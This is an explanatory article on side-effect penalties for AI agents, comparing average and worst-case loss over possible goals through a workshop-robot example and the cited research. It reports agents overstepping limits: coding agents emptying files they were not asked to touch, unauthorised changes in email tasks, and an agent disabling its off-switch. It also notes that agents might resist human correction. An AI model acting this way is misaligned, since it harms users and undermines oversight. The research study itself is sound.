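# Expected versus worst-case loss over possible goals in side-effect penalties

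## What does a side-effect penalty over possible goals measure?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that the designer of an AI agent subtracts from the agent's reward when it disrupts its surroundings during a task. Designers use these penalties because task descriptions are incomplete. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase unless the task description mentions vases. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In another, a self-driving car that optimizes only for travel time may drive fast through a puddle and soak pedestrians.

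Software agents have the same problem. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave leading coding agents 150 ordinary tasks, each with a hidden test for one kind of damage. The agents completed about 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the damage. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without appending the same text twice. The agent prevents the repetition by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to modify. The 37% is not an estimate of everyday performance, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that had already led weaker agents into harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower rates of side effects for 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, which also had traps built in. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved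 the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

A list of every forbidden effect would have no natural end. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, the problem in AI of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Penalties over possible goals need no such list because they measure damage by what it prevents. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the reward badly. The designers can correct the reward at once, but the equipment stays broken, and plans that needed it can't be carried out.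 Someone who doesn't know which goals people will turn out to have can still tell that broken equipment is bad for many of them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) accordingly defines a negative side effect as one that reduces the value still obtainable under the true reward function, which the agent does not know.

### Attainable value

Most of this literature models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment. An *action* moves the environment from one state to the next, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps from now by γ^k. The value of a state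 under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards.

A goal here is another reward function, or a set of states that someone wants to reach. Its *attainable value* in a given state is the value that the best policy for that goal would obtain from there. Krakovna and colleagues use a simple version in which a goal gives a reward of 1 when its desired state is reached and 0 otherwise. If the best policy needs N steps to get there, the attainable value is γ^N. With γ = 0.9, a goal already achieved has attainable value 1, a goal two steps away has 0.81, a goal ten steps away has about 0.35, and a goal that can no longer be achieved has 0. The same scale therefore covers both destroying an object and moving it farther away, with a larger drop for destroying it.

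The penalty depends on whose best policy the designer has in mind. The two best-known penalties, defined in the second-to-last part of this section, use the agent's own. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) objected that this protects only the agent's future abilities, and they replaced it with a probability distribution over the value functions of others in the environment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats this point, which is fair. A robot strong enough to move a crate from a doorway loses almost nothing by leaving it there, while a person behind the door may lose a lot.

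### Loss against a reference outcome

The designer measures harm as a fall from a *reference outcome*, and a poor choice of reference can give the agent bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues show how this can happen when the reference is the agent's starting state. In their small test world, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent that must preserve the starting state has an incentive to take it away.

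Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start avoids this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But an agent that earns reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt can then collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world. To prevent that, Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. This stepwise comparison has a different flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to close it.

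Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review the same options and find problems with each. Doing nothing can even be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. The difficulties shrink when only the agent can change the environment and it chooses a whole plan at the outset. The reference outcome is then the environment's initial state.

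With a reference outcome fixed, the *loss* to a goal g under a plan is

L_g(plan) = max(0, V_g(reference) − V_g(plan)),

where V_g is the goal's attainable value. If a goal stood at 0.81 and the plan leaves it at 0.35, the loss is 0.46. If the plan leaves it at 0.95, the loss is 0. Cutting off the gains in this way means that an agent cannot pay for ruining one person's goal by making another's easier.

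### The general objective

Each plan now has a task reward R and a whole list of losses, one for every possible goal. To rank the plans, the designer has to boil the list down to a single number:

score(plan) = R(plan) − λ · C(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

C is the *combining rule*. It may use the *goal distribution*, the probabilities the designer assigns to the possible goals. The *penalty weight* λ sets how much the result counts against the task reward, and the agent picks the plan with the highest score.

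Krakovna and colleagues use two tasks to explain what the penalty weight λ does. An agent that must get from one point to another can avoid breaking a vase by taking slightly longer, but an agent that must make an omelette has to break eggs. A suitable λ makes the penalty larger than the small gain from walking through the vase and smaller than the large gain from finishing the omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

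Setting λ too high has a similar effect to a ban. In the experiments in *Conservative Agency* (Turner et al.), reaching the goal square earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. No other goal was attainable afterward, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1. The score for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

The general objective is a close relative of formulas already in use. Lindner and colleagues write the reward as the specified reward minus λ times a measure of deviation from a reference state. Krakovna and colleagues describe a narrower family for that measure, which they call value-difference measures:

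Σ w_x · f(V_x(reference) − V_x(current)).

Here x ranges over the goals, w_x is a weight, and f determines how gains are treated. Setting f(d) = max(d, 0) ignores gains, while f(d) = |d| penalises them like losses. Within this family, a designer can choose the goals, the weights and f, but must combine the terms by summing them. C removes this restriction because it can also be a maximum. An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, which Naiff and Goel include in their review, took a maximum over a set of utility functions.

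### Two known penalties

*Attainable utility preservation* comes from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper. The designer supplies a set of n extra reward functions, called auxiliary rewards, alongside the task reward. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the value it could attain by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for that goal. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅. The penalty is

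Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n shows that the scaled penalty is the average change in attainable value, relative to the average attainable value after doing nothing. The later version in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops the scaling and multiplies the summed changes by λ/n, which makes the average explicit.

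The penalty uses the absolute value of each change, so it covers gains as well as losses. Covering gains matters because an agent about to be shut down can raise its attainable value for nearly every goal by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise this. In a small test world with an off-switch, the agent penalised only for decreases disabled it, while the agent penalised for all changes did not.

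Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 reward functions by default and found that five were enough. They attribute this to attainable values rising and falling together, so an action that makes one arbitrary goal harder to achieve tends to do the same to many others, perhaps including the one people actually have. For the much larger game worlds of the 2020 paper, they needed only one auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress images of the game that were collected while the agent moved at random. In the default configuration, the penalized agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half the side effects.

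Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a reason for averaging. It considers an agent that does not know the true reward function but learns it with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, the agent acts optimally if it maximises the average reward over the possible reward functions, minus p/(1 − p) times the average shortfall in attainable value relative to a do-nothing policy. The fraction serves as λ. It is about 0.11 when p = 0.1, where the agent expects a long wait to learn the reward function, and 1 when p = 0.5. The shortfall in this formula can be negative, so a gain for one goal offsets a loss to another, unlike in the definition of loss above.

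The *future-task method* of Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper starts from a bonus. After its current task, the agent may receive another one in the same environment, and nobody tidies up in between. The bonus is the average attainable value over the possible later tasks:

β · Σ F(i) · V_i.

F(i) is the probability of task i, V_i is γ^N for a task that takes N steps, and β is the weight. A further factor depends on whether the current task has ended, but it does not affect the averaging. On its own, this bonus makes the agent take the sushi off the belt, because later tasks might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical copy of the agent that has done nothing so far. The agent gets credit for a later task only when both it and the copy have reached the desired state, so it gains nothing by being quicker than the copy.

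Where actions have certain outcomes, the credit equals min(V_i(reference), V_i(current)), and a line of algebra connects it to loss:

V_i(reference) − min(V_i(reference), V_i(current)) = max(0, V_i(reference) − V_i(current)).

Because the agent cannot influence the reference term, maximising the average credit gives it the same incentives as minimising the average loss. The equality may not hold if the environment involves chance.

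Both methods average over possible goals, and neither rests on evidence about what people want. Krakovna and colleagues chose by hand a distribution in which every state is equally likely to be the next goal, and sampled ten goals from it in their experiments. Turner and colleagues picked goals at random or, in the larger game worlds, used a network trained on random exploration. Where the probabilities should come from is a separate question from how to combine the losses, so an example can take them as given.

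### The workshop example

A robot must clear a shared workshop before the next user arrives. It can do nothing, put everything loose in the bin, or pack everything into boxes. Binning clears the room fastest and earns a task reward of 1.0. Boxing earns 0.9, and doing nothing earns 0. The robot does not know what the next user will want, but its designer has assigned probabilities to four possible goals. All the numbers are invented to make the combining rules easy to compare.

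| | Probability of goal | Do nothing | Bin everything loose | Box everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task reward** | | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Loss to each goal** | | | | |
| Use the bench | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect paints | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recover a one-off specimen | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Find every object exactly where it was | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Attainable value here means what the next user can still achieve, regardless of what the robot could achieve. The reference outcome is the workshop as the robot found it, so doing nothing has a loss of 0 in every row, as it would for any added goal.

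Somebody who wants the bench is better off after either kind of clearing, and the gain counts as a loss of 0. Attainable utility preservation would penalise this gain, because it penalises change in both directions. For somebody who wants the paints, both plans are a minor nuisance, since binning means replacing a few tubes and boxing means opening some boxes. The specimen is irreplaceable, so binning it takes the attainable value of the goal of having it from 1 to 0, while boxing it only means the user has to search for it. The last goal belongs to someone who needs to find their things in the order they laid them out, so any clearing defeats it.

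Boxing and binning differ in only two entries. Boxing earns 0.1 less task reward than binning, but it reduces the loss to a goal with probability 0.02 by 0.9. Whether the robot should box, bin, or leave the workshop alone depends on λ and the combining rule.

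## How do the average and the worst case treat the same losses?

Under the average, putting everything loose in the bin has a loss of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.13, and boxing everything has a loss of 0.112, which is only 0.018 lower. Under the worst case, both plans have a loss of 1, because both completely fail the person who wants to find every object exactly where it was.

The most direct comparison of the two rules in the side-effects literature is in *Be Considerate*, where Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained an agent on each rule in the same small world.

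### The three formulas

The paper's running example is a kitchen that university students share. An agent learns by trial and error to do its own task there, and other people come in only after it stops. They follow fixed policies, so the agent cannot bargain with them or change their habits. The designer represents what these people might want with a finite set of value functions, each with a probability.

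At every step the agent earns α₁ · r, where r is its own reward. On the step that ends its task it also earns γ · α₂ · F, where F summarizes the others' prospects from then on. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. An agent with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else, while one with α₁ = 0 gives its own reward no weight. Multiplying both coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, so the ratio α₂/α₁ acts as the penalty weight λ.

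They define F in three ways. Here P(g) is the probability of goal g, and V_g is its value in the state where the agent starts or ends:

- *Expected future return:* Σ P(g) · V_g(end)
- *Worst-case future return:* the smallest V_g(end) among all goals with P(g) > 0
- *Penalize negative change:* Σ P(g) · min(V_g(end), V_g(start))

Maximising the third formula minimises the expected loss, as in the future-task method, but with the starting state as the reference outcome. The first formula has no reference outcome, so a gain for one goal can offset a loss for another.

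The second formula depends on the goal with the lowest value at the end, which need not be the goal that lost the most, so it is not quite the worst-case loss. Suppose one goal has a value of 0.1 whatever the agent does, while another falls from 1 to 0.2. The minimum is 0.1 before and after, although the worst-case loss is 0.8. In their preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that the minimum may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters. That holds only if the disaster leaves the affected goal with a lower value than all the others.

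The first two formulas also reward helping, because they don't compare values with their starting levels. In one kitchen test of the first formula, the agent had no use for the oven but spent a step turning it on, which saved the next cook two steps. The second formula would reward only help for whoever is worst placed. The third gives no credit for raising a value above its starting level, but as the preprint points out, good can still cancel harm within a single value function. If an agent hid a cook's salt and preheated her oven, her value might stay the same, and the formula would show no loss.

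All three formulas share a flaw that doesn't depend on how they combine goals. The agent receives F only when it finishes, so if F is negative, it may do better by never finishing. Suppose γ = 0.9, α₁ = 1, α₂ = 10 and each step has a reward of −1. Wandering forever gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, while finishing at once with F = −2 gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 × (−2) = −19. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the first formula avoids this problem if there is no discounting (γ = 1), every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Wandering forever then gives a total of minus infinity, while finishing gives a finite total. The proof requires only that F is finite and α₁ is positive, so it also applies to the other two formulas.

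### The doll experiment

Six agents share a gridworld, a floor plan made of squares. Each enters alone at its own entry point, wants to play with a doll, and leaves the way it came. Every step gives a reward of −1. Agent 1 is the one that learns, with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 10 and a uniform distribution over the six agents' value functions. Under the average, saving one agent one step is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, of agent 1's own steps. Under the worst case, it is worth 10 steps if that agent is the only one at the greatest distance, and nothing otherwise.

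With the expected future return, agent 1 leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents. With the worst-case future return, it puts the doll where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest. With the third formula, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. For comparison, the paper also describes an agent that considers only its own future abilities, which leaves the doll at its own entry point, where it would be easy to reach on a return visit. An agent without F walks out with the doll.

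This is one gridworld example, and the paper doesn't report how much each agent gains or loses. A poster on the same work by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, shows the same result but gives α₂ as 5. Either both values produce this result or one of them is a misprint.

The paper's quantitative tests used only the first formula, and the agent knew for certain which value function would come next. With a single value function, the average and the minimum are the same number, so the tests could not have shown a difference between the two rules. They do show that F changes the agent's behaviour. In one test, the next cook had an allergy, and the agent spent two extra steps disinfecting the kitchen. An agent that considered only its own future abilities spent one step cleaning, and the next cook could not finish. In another test, Alizadeh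 Alamdari and colleagues raised α₂ until the agent lost more reward by hauling materials for its successor than the successor gained, so the average reward of the two fell.

### Why the rules choose different places

A simpler version of the doll problem has four equally likely users at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line.

| Position of the doll | Distances to the four users | Total distance | Furthest distance |
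|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 3, 5 | 17 | 5 |
| 9 | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 25 | 9 |

Any spot from 1 to 2 has the lowest total distance, 11, and so the lowest average. Spot 5 keeps the furthest user as close as possible, at a distance of 5, but raises the total to 17. Moving the doll from 2 to 5 brings it 3 closer to the user at 10 and takes it 3 farther from each of the others. Ogryczak and Zawadzki describe the same conflict in siting public facilities, where choosing the centre can greatly increase the total distance people travel.

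The third formula leaves the doll wherever it starts between 0 and 10, because any move takes it farther from at least one user. If it starts at 9, moving it to 2 would bring it 7 closer to three of the users, but the formula counts only the 7 that the fourth user loses. In the doll experiment, then, we can't judge from the third formula's choice whether the doll started in a good place.

### Sensitivity to probabilities

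The average loss depends on the goal distribution. If the user at 10 has a probability of 0.01 and the other three have 0.33 each, the spot with the lowest average loss is 1. If the user at 10 has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, it is 10. Minimizing the worst-case loss puts the doll at 5 in both cases. That spot changes only when the probability of the user at 10 is exactly zero, when it moves to 1, midway between 0 and 2.

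A designer who uses the worst case must decide whether each goal's probability is zero, but doesn't have to decide whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution may lead the agent to neglect or even harm others. Any large enough error in the probabilities can do this when the designer uses the average, whereas with the worst case only errors about which goals belong on the list matter.

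### Sensitivity to scale

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list as one limitation of their approach that one person's rewards may run into the thousands while another's stay in single digits. This difference in scale is a problem for both the average and the worst case. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, a survey of rules for combining individual welfare, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) explain that adding people's welfare requires comparable units, while ranking outcomes by the position of the worst-off requires comparable levels.

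Suppose the user at 0 has a value 20 lower than before, wherever the doll is. Every total falls by 20, so the average is still highest with the doll anywhere from 1 to 2. But that user now always has the lowest value, so the minimum is highest with the doll at 0. Measuring losses instead of final values solves this problem, because the 20 appears in both the reference outcome and the plan and cancels out. The choice of units still matters, though. If each step counts ten times as much for the user at 10, the best spot moves to 10 under the average and to about 9.1 under the worst case.

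The worst case requires less information in one respect, because its best spot depends only on the order of the losses. Squaring all the distances leaves that spot at 5, since the furthest user is still the furthest, but moves the best spot under the average to 3.25. This advantage disappears once the designer subtracts λ times the result from a task reward, because the size of the result then matters too.

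A common way to compare goals with different units is to set each goal's worst available outcome to 0 and its best to 1. d'Aspremont and Gevers report an objection by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option ranks first. If a goal's values run from 0 to 10, a drop of 5 is a loss of 0.5. Adding an option worth −90, which nobody would choose, reduces that loss to 0.05. The γ^N scale for attainable value avoids this because its 0 and 1 don't depend on which options are available. It still treats goals of very different importance alike, so someone who can never recover a pencil has the same loss of 1 as someone who can never recover a unique specimen.

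### Harm below the worst loss

The worst-case penalty depends only on the largest loss. Once the workshop robot has disturbed the original layout, that loss is already 1, and destroying the specimen doesn't increase it. Boxing and binning therefore get the same penalty, and binning scores higher at every value of λ because it earns 0.1 more task reward.

The worst case can't distinguish between outcomes whose lowest utilities are equal. Bouveret and Lemaître call this the "drowning effect" in *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*. In their example, a group in which everyone has utility 0 ties with a group in which one person has 0 and everyone else has 1,000. The worst case therefore fails the Pareto principle, which requires a rule to prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The average satisfies the principle as long as every goal has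 a positive probability.

Ranking by the worst case often produces ties in practice. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) ranked search systems submitted to a 2021 competition by their scores on their worst queries, and 83% of them tied. Most systems fail completely on at least one query, either because each has its own weakness or because all systems fail on the same queries. Similarly, a long list of possible goals is likely to include one that almost any useful plan ruins.

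The drowning effect also causes difficulty for an agent that acts over many steps. After the robot has moved the first carefully placed chisel, its worst-case loss can't rise, so a plan that goes on to smash things may have the same penalty as one that doesn't. *Selecting preferred solutions in the minimax approach to dynamic programming problems* links the effect to failures of the optimality principle, which holds that the remaining part of an optimal plan is itself optimal.

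### Comparing the second-worst loss

*Leximin*, a name that d'Aspremont and Gevers credit to the economist Amartya Sen, compares plans by their worst case first, then breaks ties using their other losses. Each plan's losses are sorted from largest to smallest, and the plan with the smaller loss at the first position where the lists differ ranks higher. Binning gives 1, 1, 0.1, 0 and boxing gives 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, so boxing ranks higher because its second-largest loss is smaller. Reducing one loss without changing the others always improves a plan's rank, which restores the Pareto principle.

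Bouveret and Lemaître compute the leximin choice in stages. In one of their examples, three people receive one object each, and four of the six possible allocations give the worst-off person a utility of 3, the highest achievable. They keep that minimum at 3 and raise the second-lowest utility to its maximum of 7, which eliminates one of the four. Raising the highest utility to 9 then leaves a single allocation.

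Leximin still gives strict priority to the worst-off. It ranks the utilities 2, 2, 1, 2 above 4, 1, 5, 1, because the lowest entries tie at 1 and the second-lowest is 2 instead of 1. The preferred list has a total of 7, compared with 11 for the other. D'Aspremont and Gevers record the standard criticism that the slightest gain for the worst-off takes precedence over very large losses to everybody else. Leximin also doesn't use probabilities, and in the workshop it still ranks doing nothing first.

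Leximin is also hard to fit into the general objective, which needs a single number to multiply by λ. Bouveret and Lemaître note that no numerical function can represent leximin in general, although some can when the set of possible outcomes is finite. For losses, one such function is the sum of L^q, where q is high enough for one large loss to outweigh several slightly smaller ones. For a single loss of 1 to outweigh four losses of 0.99, q must be at least 138. At that power, a loss of 0.5 contributes about 3 × 10⁻⁴², which almost any difference in task reward will outweigh. A designer can avoid this problem by first setting a minimum task reward and then using leximin only among the plans that reach it. If the robot has to earn at least 0.9, leximin selects boxing.

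Weighting losses by rank gives a single number without such extreme powers. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, a follow-up to *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest larger caring coefficients for people with lower expected returns, but they don't test the idea. Economists call rank-weighted rules *generalized Gini*. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off gives the worst case. In the workshop, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from the largest loss to the smallest, give 0.72 for binning and 0.45 for boxing. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.28 for binning, 0.45 for boxing and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot boxes. However, the weights are assigned to ranks rather than goals, so the result would be the same if the specimen's probability were 0.5 instead of 0.02.

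## When does averaging protect people, and when does it sacrifice a rare goal?

Unlike rank weights, the average accounts for how likely each goal is. The best argument for averaging comes from a game in which an agent acts first and learns later what people want. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) defines this game.

### The delayed-specification game

A human and an AI assistant both see the state of the environment, but only the human knows the true reward function. All the assistant knows about the reward is the goal distribution, until the human announces the true reward at a random time t. The assistant has to follow the same plan until t whatever the true reward is, and then switches to the best policy for that reward. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who heads for a spot within easy reach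 of several likely customers.

The assistant tries to collect as much reward as possible on average. If the announcement comes at time t, its total under a reward function R is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1)R(s_(t−1)) + γ^t · V_R(s_t),

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states it passes through, and V_R(s_t) is the attainable value of R at the moment of the announcement. The assistant doesn't know R before t, so its route can't depend on R. To get the expected total, we can therefore replace R with the average reward function and V_R with the average attainable value. The average thus follows from maximising an expected total, without any separate assumption about fairness between goals.

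If the human has a fixed probability p of making the announcement at each step, the game reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve. Each state is then worth

(1 − p) · (average reward) + p · (average attainable value),

and the discount factor shrinks from γ to (1 − p)γ. Dividing by 1 − p gives the penalty weight λ = p/(1 − p) from the first section. Turner and colleagues write that this weight grows without limit as p approaches 0, but this is a slip, because p/(1 − p) approaches 0. Their main theorem has the same implication: if the announcement never comes, the assistant can do no better than to maximise the average reward.

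### What the argument assumes

For averaging to protect people, the goal distribution has to be right. Turner and colleagues concede that it is hard to specify in practice. They think existing side-effect penalties are fairly insensitive to the choice of distribution, but they leave the proof to future work.

The values also have to be on a common scale, since averaging adds reward under one goal to reward under another. The scaling in attainable utility preservation doesn't put them on one, because it divides the changes for all goals by the same total. A goal whose rewards are ten times larger therefore still counts ten times as much.

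The designer must also be indifferent to risk. Suppose the Uber driver expects a call from one of two equally likely customers, who are four steps apart. With γ = 0.9, waiting in the middle gives an attainable value of 0.81 for either customer. Waiting next to one of them gives 1 for that customer and about 0.66 for the other, an average of 0.83. A driver who maximises the average therefore waits next to one customer, but anyone who cares more about the customer farther away would prefer the middle.

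Finally, the announcement has to come no matter what the assistant does. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own future abilities might prevent people from correcting it, or move so far away that they can't reach it.

### Tests with random goals

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one. If so, a designer could average the loss over a very crude set of goals.

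Turner and colleagues tested this in two gridworlds. In one, the agent can push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In the other, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth. The researchers used 20 random reward functions in the penalty, then drew 1,000 new ones and calculated what the agent would have earned under each by following its own plan for ten steps and then the best plan for the new function. The penalised agent earned more than an unpenalised one on 78% of the draws in the crate world, but on only 49% in the other. The median difference in that second world was almost zero, but the penalised agent still earned more on average because some of its wins were large. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ.

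They also scored the agents on a reward function that punished the side effect and on its exact opposite. The penalised agent led by 472 and 495 points on the first and trailed by only 2 and 20 on the second, so it could still serve two opposed goals. But the 1,000 new reward functions came from the same distribution as the 20 in the penalty, which ensured that the penalty's probabilities and scale were right. A designer can't count on that elsewhere.

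In 2020, Turner and colleagues ran a larger test in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignores. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

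The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps to produce its single auxiliary reward, then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward from different situations. It then trained on the task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
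|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than this one in two of the tasks, but the agent usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because using more had reduced side effects in their earlier gridworlds. Raising the penalty weight far enough made the agent stop moving, so even an averaged penalty can produce an inert agent.

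Like the kitchen tests, SafeLife doesn't show whether the average or the worst case is better, because the penalty used a single goal. It supports the idea that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, but this gives no protection when an action ruins one goal and leaves most others unaffected, as binning the specimen does.

An appendix to the SafeLife paper considers an agent that can certainly get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. It shows that, on a scale from 0 to 1, no goal's attainable value can differ between the two states by more than 1 − γ^k. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and k = 2, the limit is 0.19. So an agent that can quickly undo what it has done can't have lowered any goal's attainable value by much, however rare the goal is. The choice of combining rule matters most for actions that are slow or impossible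 to reverse.

### A later test with a trapped person

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested an average that ignores gains, as expected loss does. Their gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns reward for reaching a target quickly, and smashing vats can open a shortcut. The penalty is the fall in attainable value compared with doing nothing at that step, averaged over random reward functions.

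The penalty raised the share of vats that survived from about 4% to 99.5% in the simplest level, but only from 50% to 67% in a harder one. It had a worse effect when somebody was trapped in a vat on the shortest path. The unpenalised agent freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, only because the vat was in its way, while the penalised agent did so in 0.3%.

Doing nothing also leaves the trapped person in the vat, so the penalty counts leaving them there as no loss and ignores the gain from freeing them. This happens even though the person's goals are not rare in any relevant sense. When Tong and colleagues added a reward for the average change in attainable value from the trapped person's position, the agent rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes.

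### The workshop robot and the specimen

Averaging lets the workshop robot destroy the specimen for most moderate values of the penalty weight λ. Using the expected losses from the last section, binning scores 1 − 0.130λ and boxing scores 0.9 − 0.112λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Do nothing | Bin everything loose | Box everything | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.870 | 0.788 | Bin |
| 5 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.340 | Bin |
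| 6 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.228 | Box |
| 8 | 0 | −0.040 | 0.004 | Box |
| 9 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.108 | Do nothing |

A designer who wants the robot to choose boxing has to set λ between 0.1/0.018 (about 5.6) and 0.9/0.112 (about 8.0). At lower values the robot chooses binning, and at higher values it leaves the workshop alone.

The upper limit depends mostly on the person who wants to find every object exactly where it was. No kind of clearing can help them, so they add 0.08 to the expected loss of both plans. If that person wanted the bench instead, boxing would have an expected loss of only 0.032, and the robot would keep boxing until λ reached about 28, while the lower limit would still be 5.6. A goal that no useful plan can satisfy therefore narrows the range of λ that protects a goal a careful plan could satisfy.

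### Why the average gives up the specimen

Boxing costs 0.1 of task reward and reduces the specimen owner's loss by 0.9. If P is the probability that the next user wants the specimen, the robot boxes rather than bins only when

λ · P · 0.9 > 0.1.

With λ = 1, P would have to be above 0.11 to change the robot's choice, but it is 0.02. This low probability is enough to explain the choice, even if the designer got every number right.

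The designer may also have *underestimated the probability* of the rare goal. Suppose that 15% of users actually want the specimen and correspondingly fewer want the bench. At λ = 1, averaging with the correct probabilities would favor boxing, but a robot that still uses 0.02 will bin the specimen. Small samples make such errors likely. A goal with a probability of 0.02 has an 82% chance of being absent from a random sample of ten goals, the number that Krakovna and colleagues used, and a 55% chance with a sample of 30. Including it with 95% probability would take 149 draws. If the goal is missing, its weight is zero, and no λ will make the robot box. If it appears once in a sample of ten, its weight is 0.1, and the robot boxes once λ passes 1.1.

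Another possible cause is that the 0-to-1 scale understates the stakes, because it counts every total loss as 1. If losing the specimen is really ten times as bad as failing to find the old layout, the expected losses become 0.31 for binning and 0.13 for boxing, and the robot chooses boxing at any λ between about 0.6 and 6.9. The average depends on probability multiplied by stakes, so making the specimen ten times as important has the same effect on the choice between bins and boxes as making it ten times as likely. A designer can correct for this by weighting the goals, but has to know which goals need a weight.

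In the delayed-specification game, gains can also cancel losses. Suppose that binning raises the attainable value of using the bench by 0.2, while boxing raises it by only 0.15 because the boxes take up space. Six users in ten want the bench, so the average net loss falls to 0.01 for binning and 0.022 for boxing. Binning now has both the higher task reward and the lower penalty, so the specimen is sacrificed for a slight convenience to the majority. Raising λ only increases binning's advantage over boxing.

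Forbidding this kind of trade can also prevent a rescue. In Tong and colleagues' gridworld, the agent rescues the trapped person only because the gain to that person outweighs the loss from a broken vat.

### Should a rare goal lose if the numbers are right?

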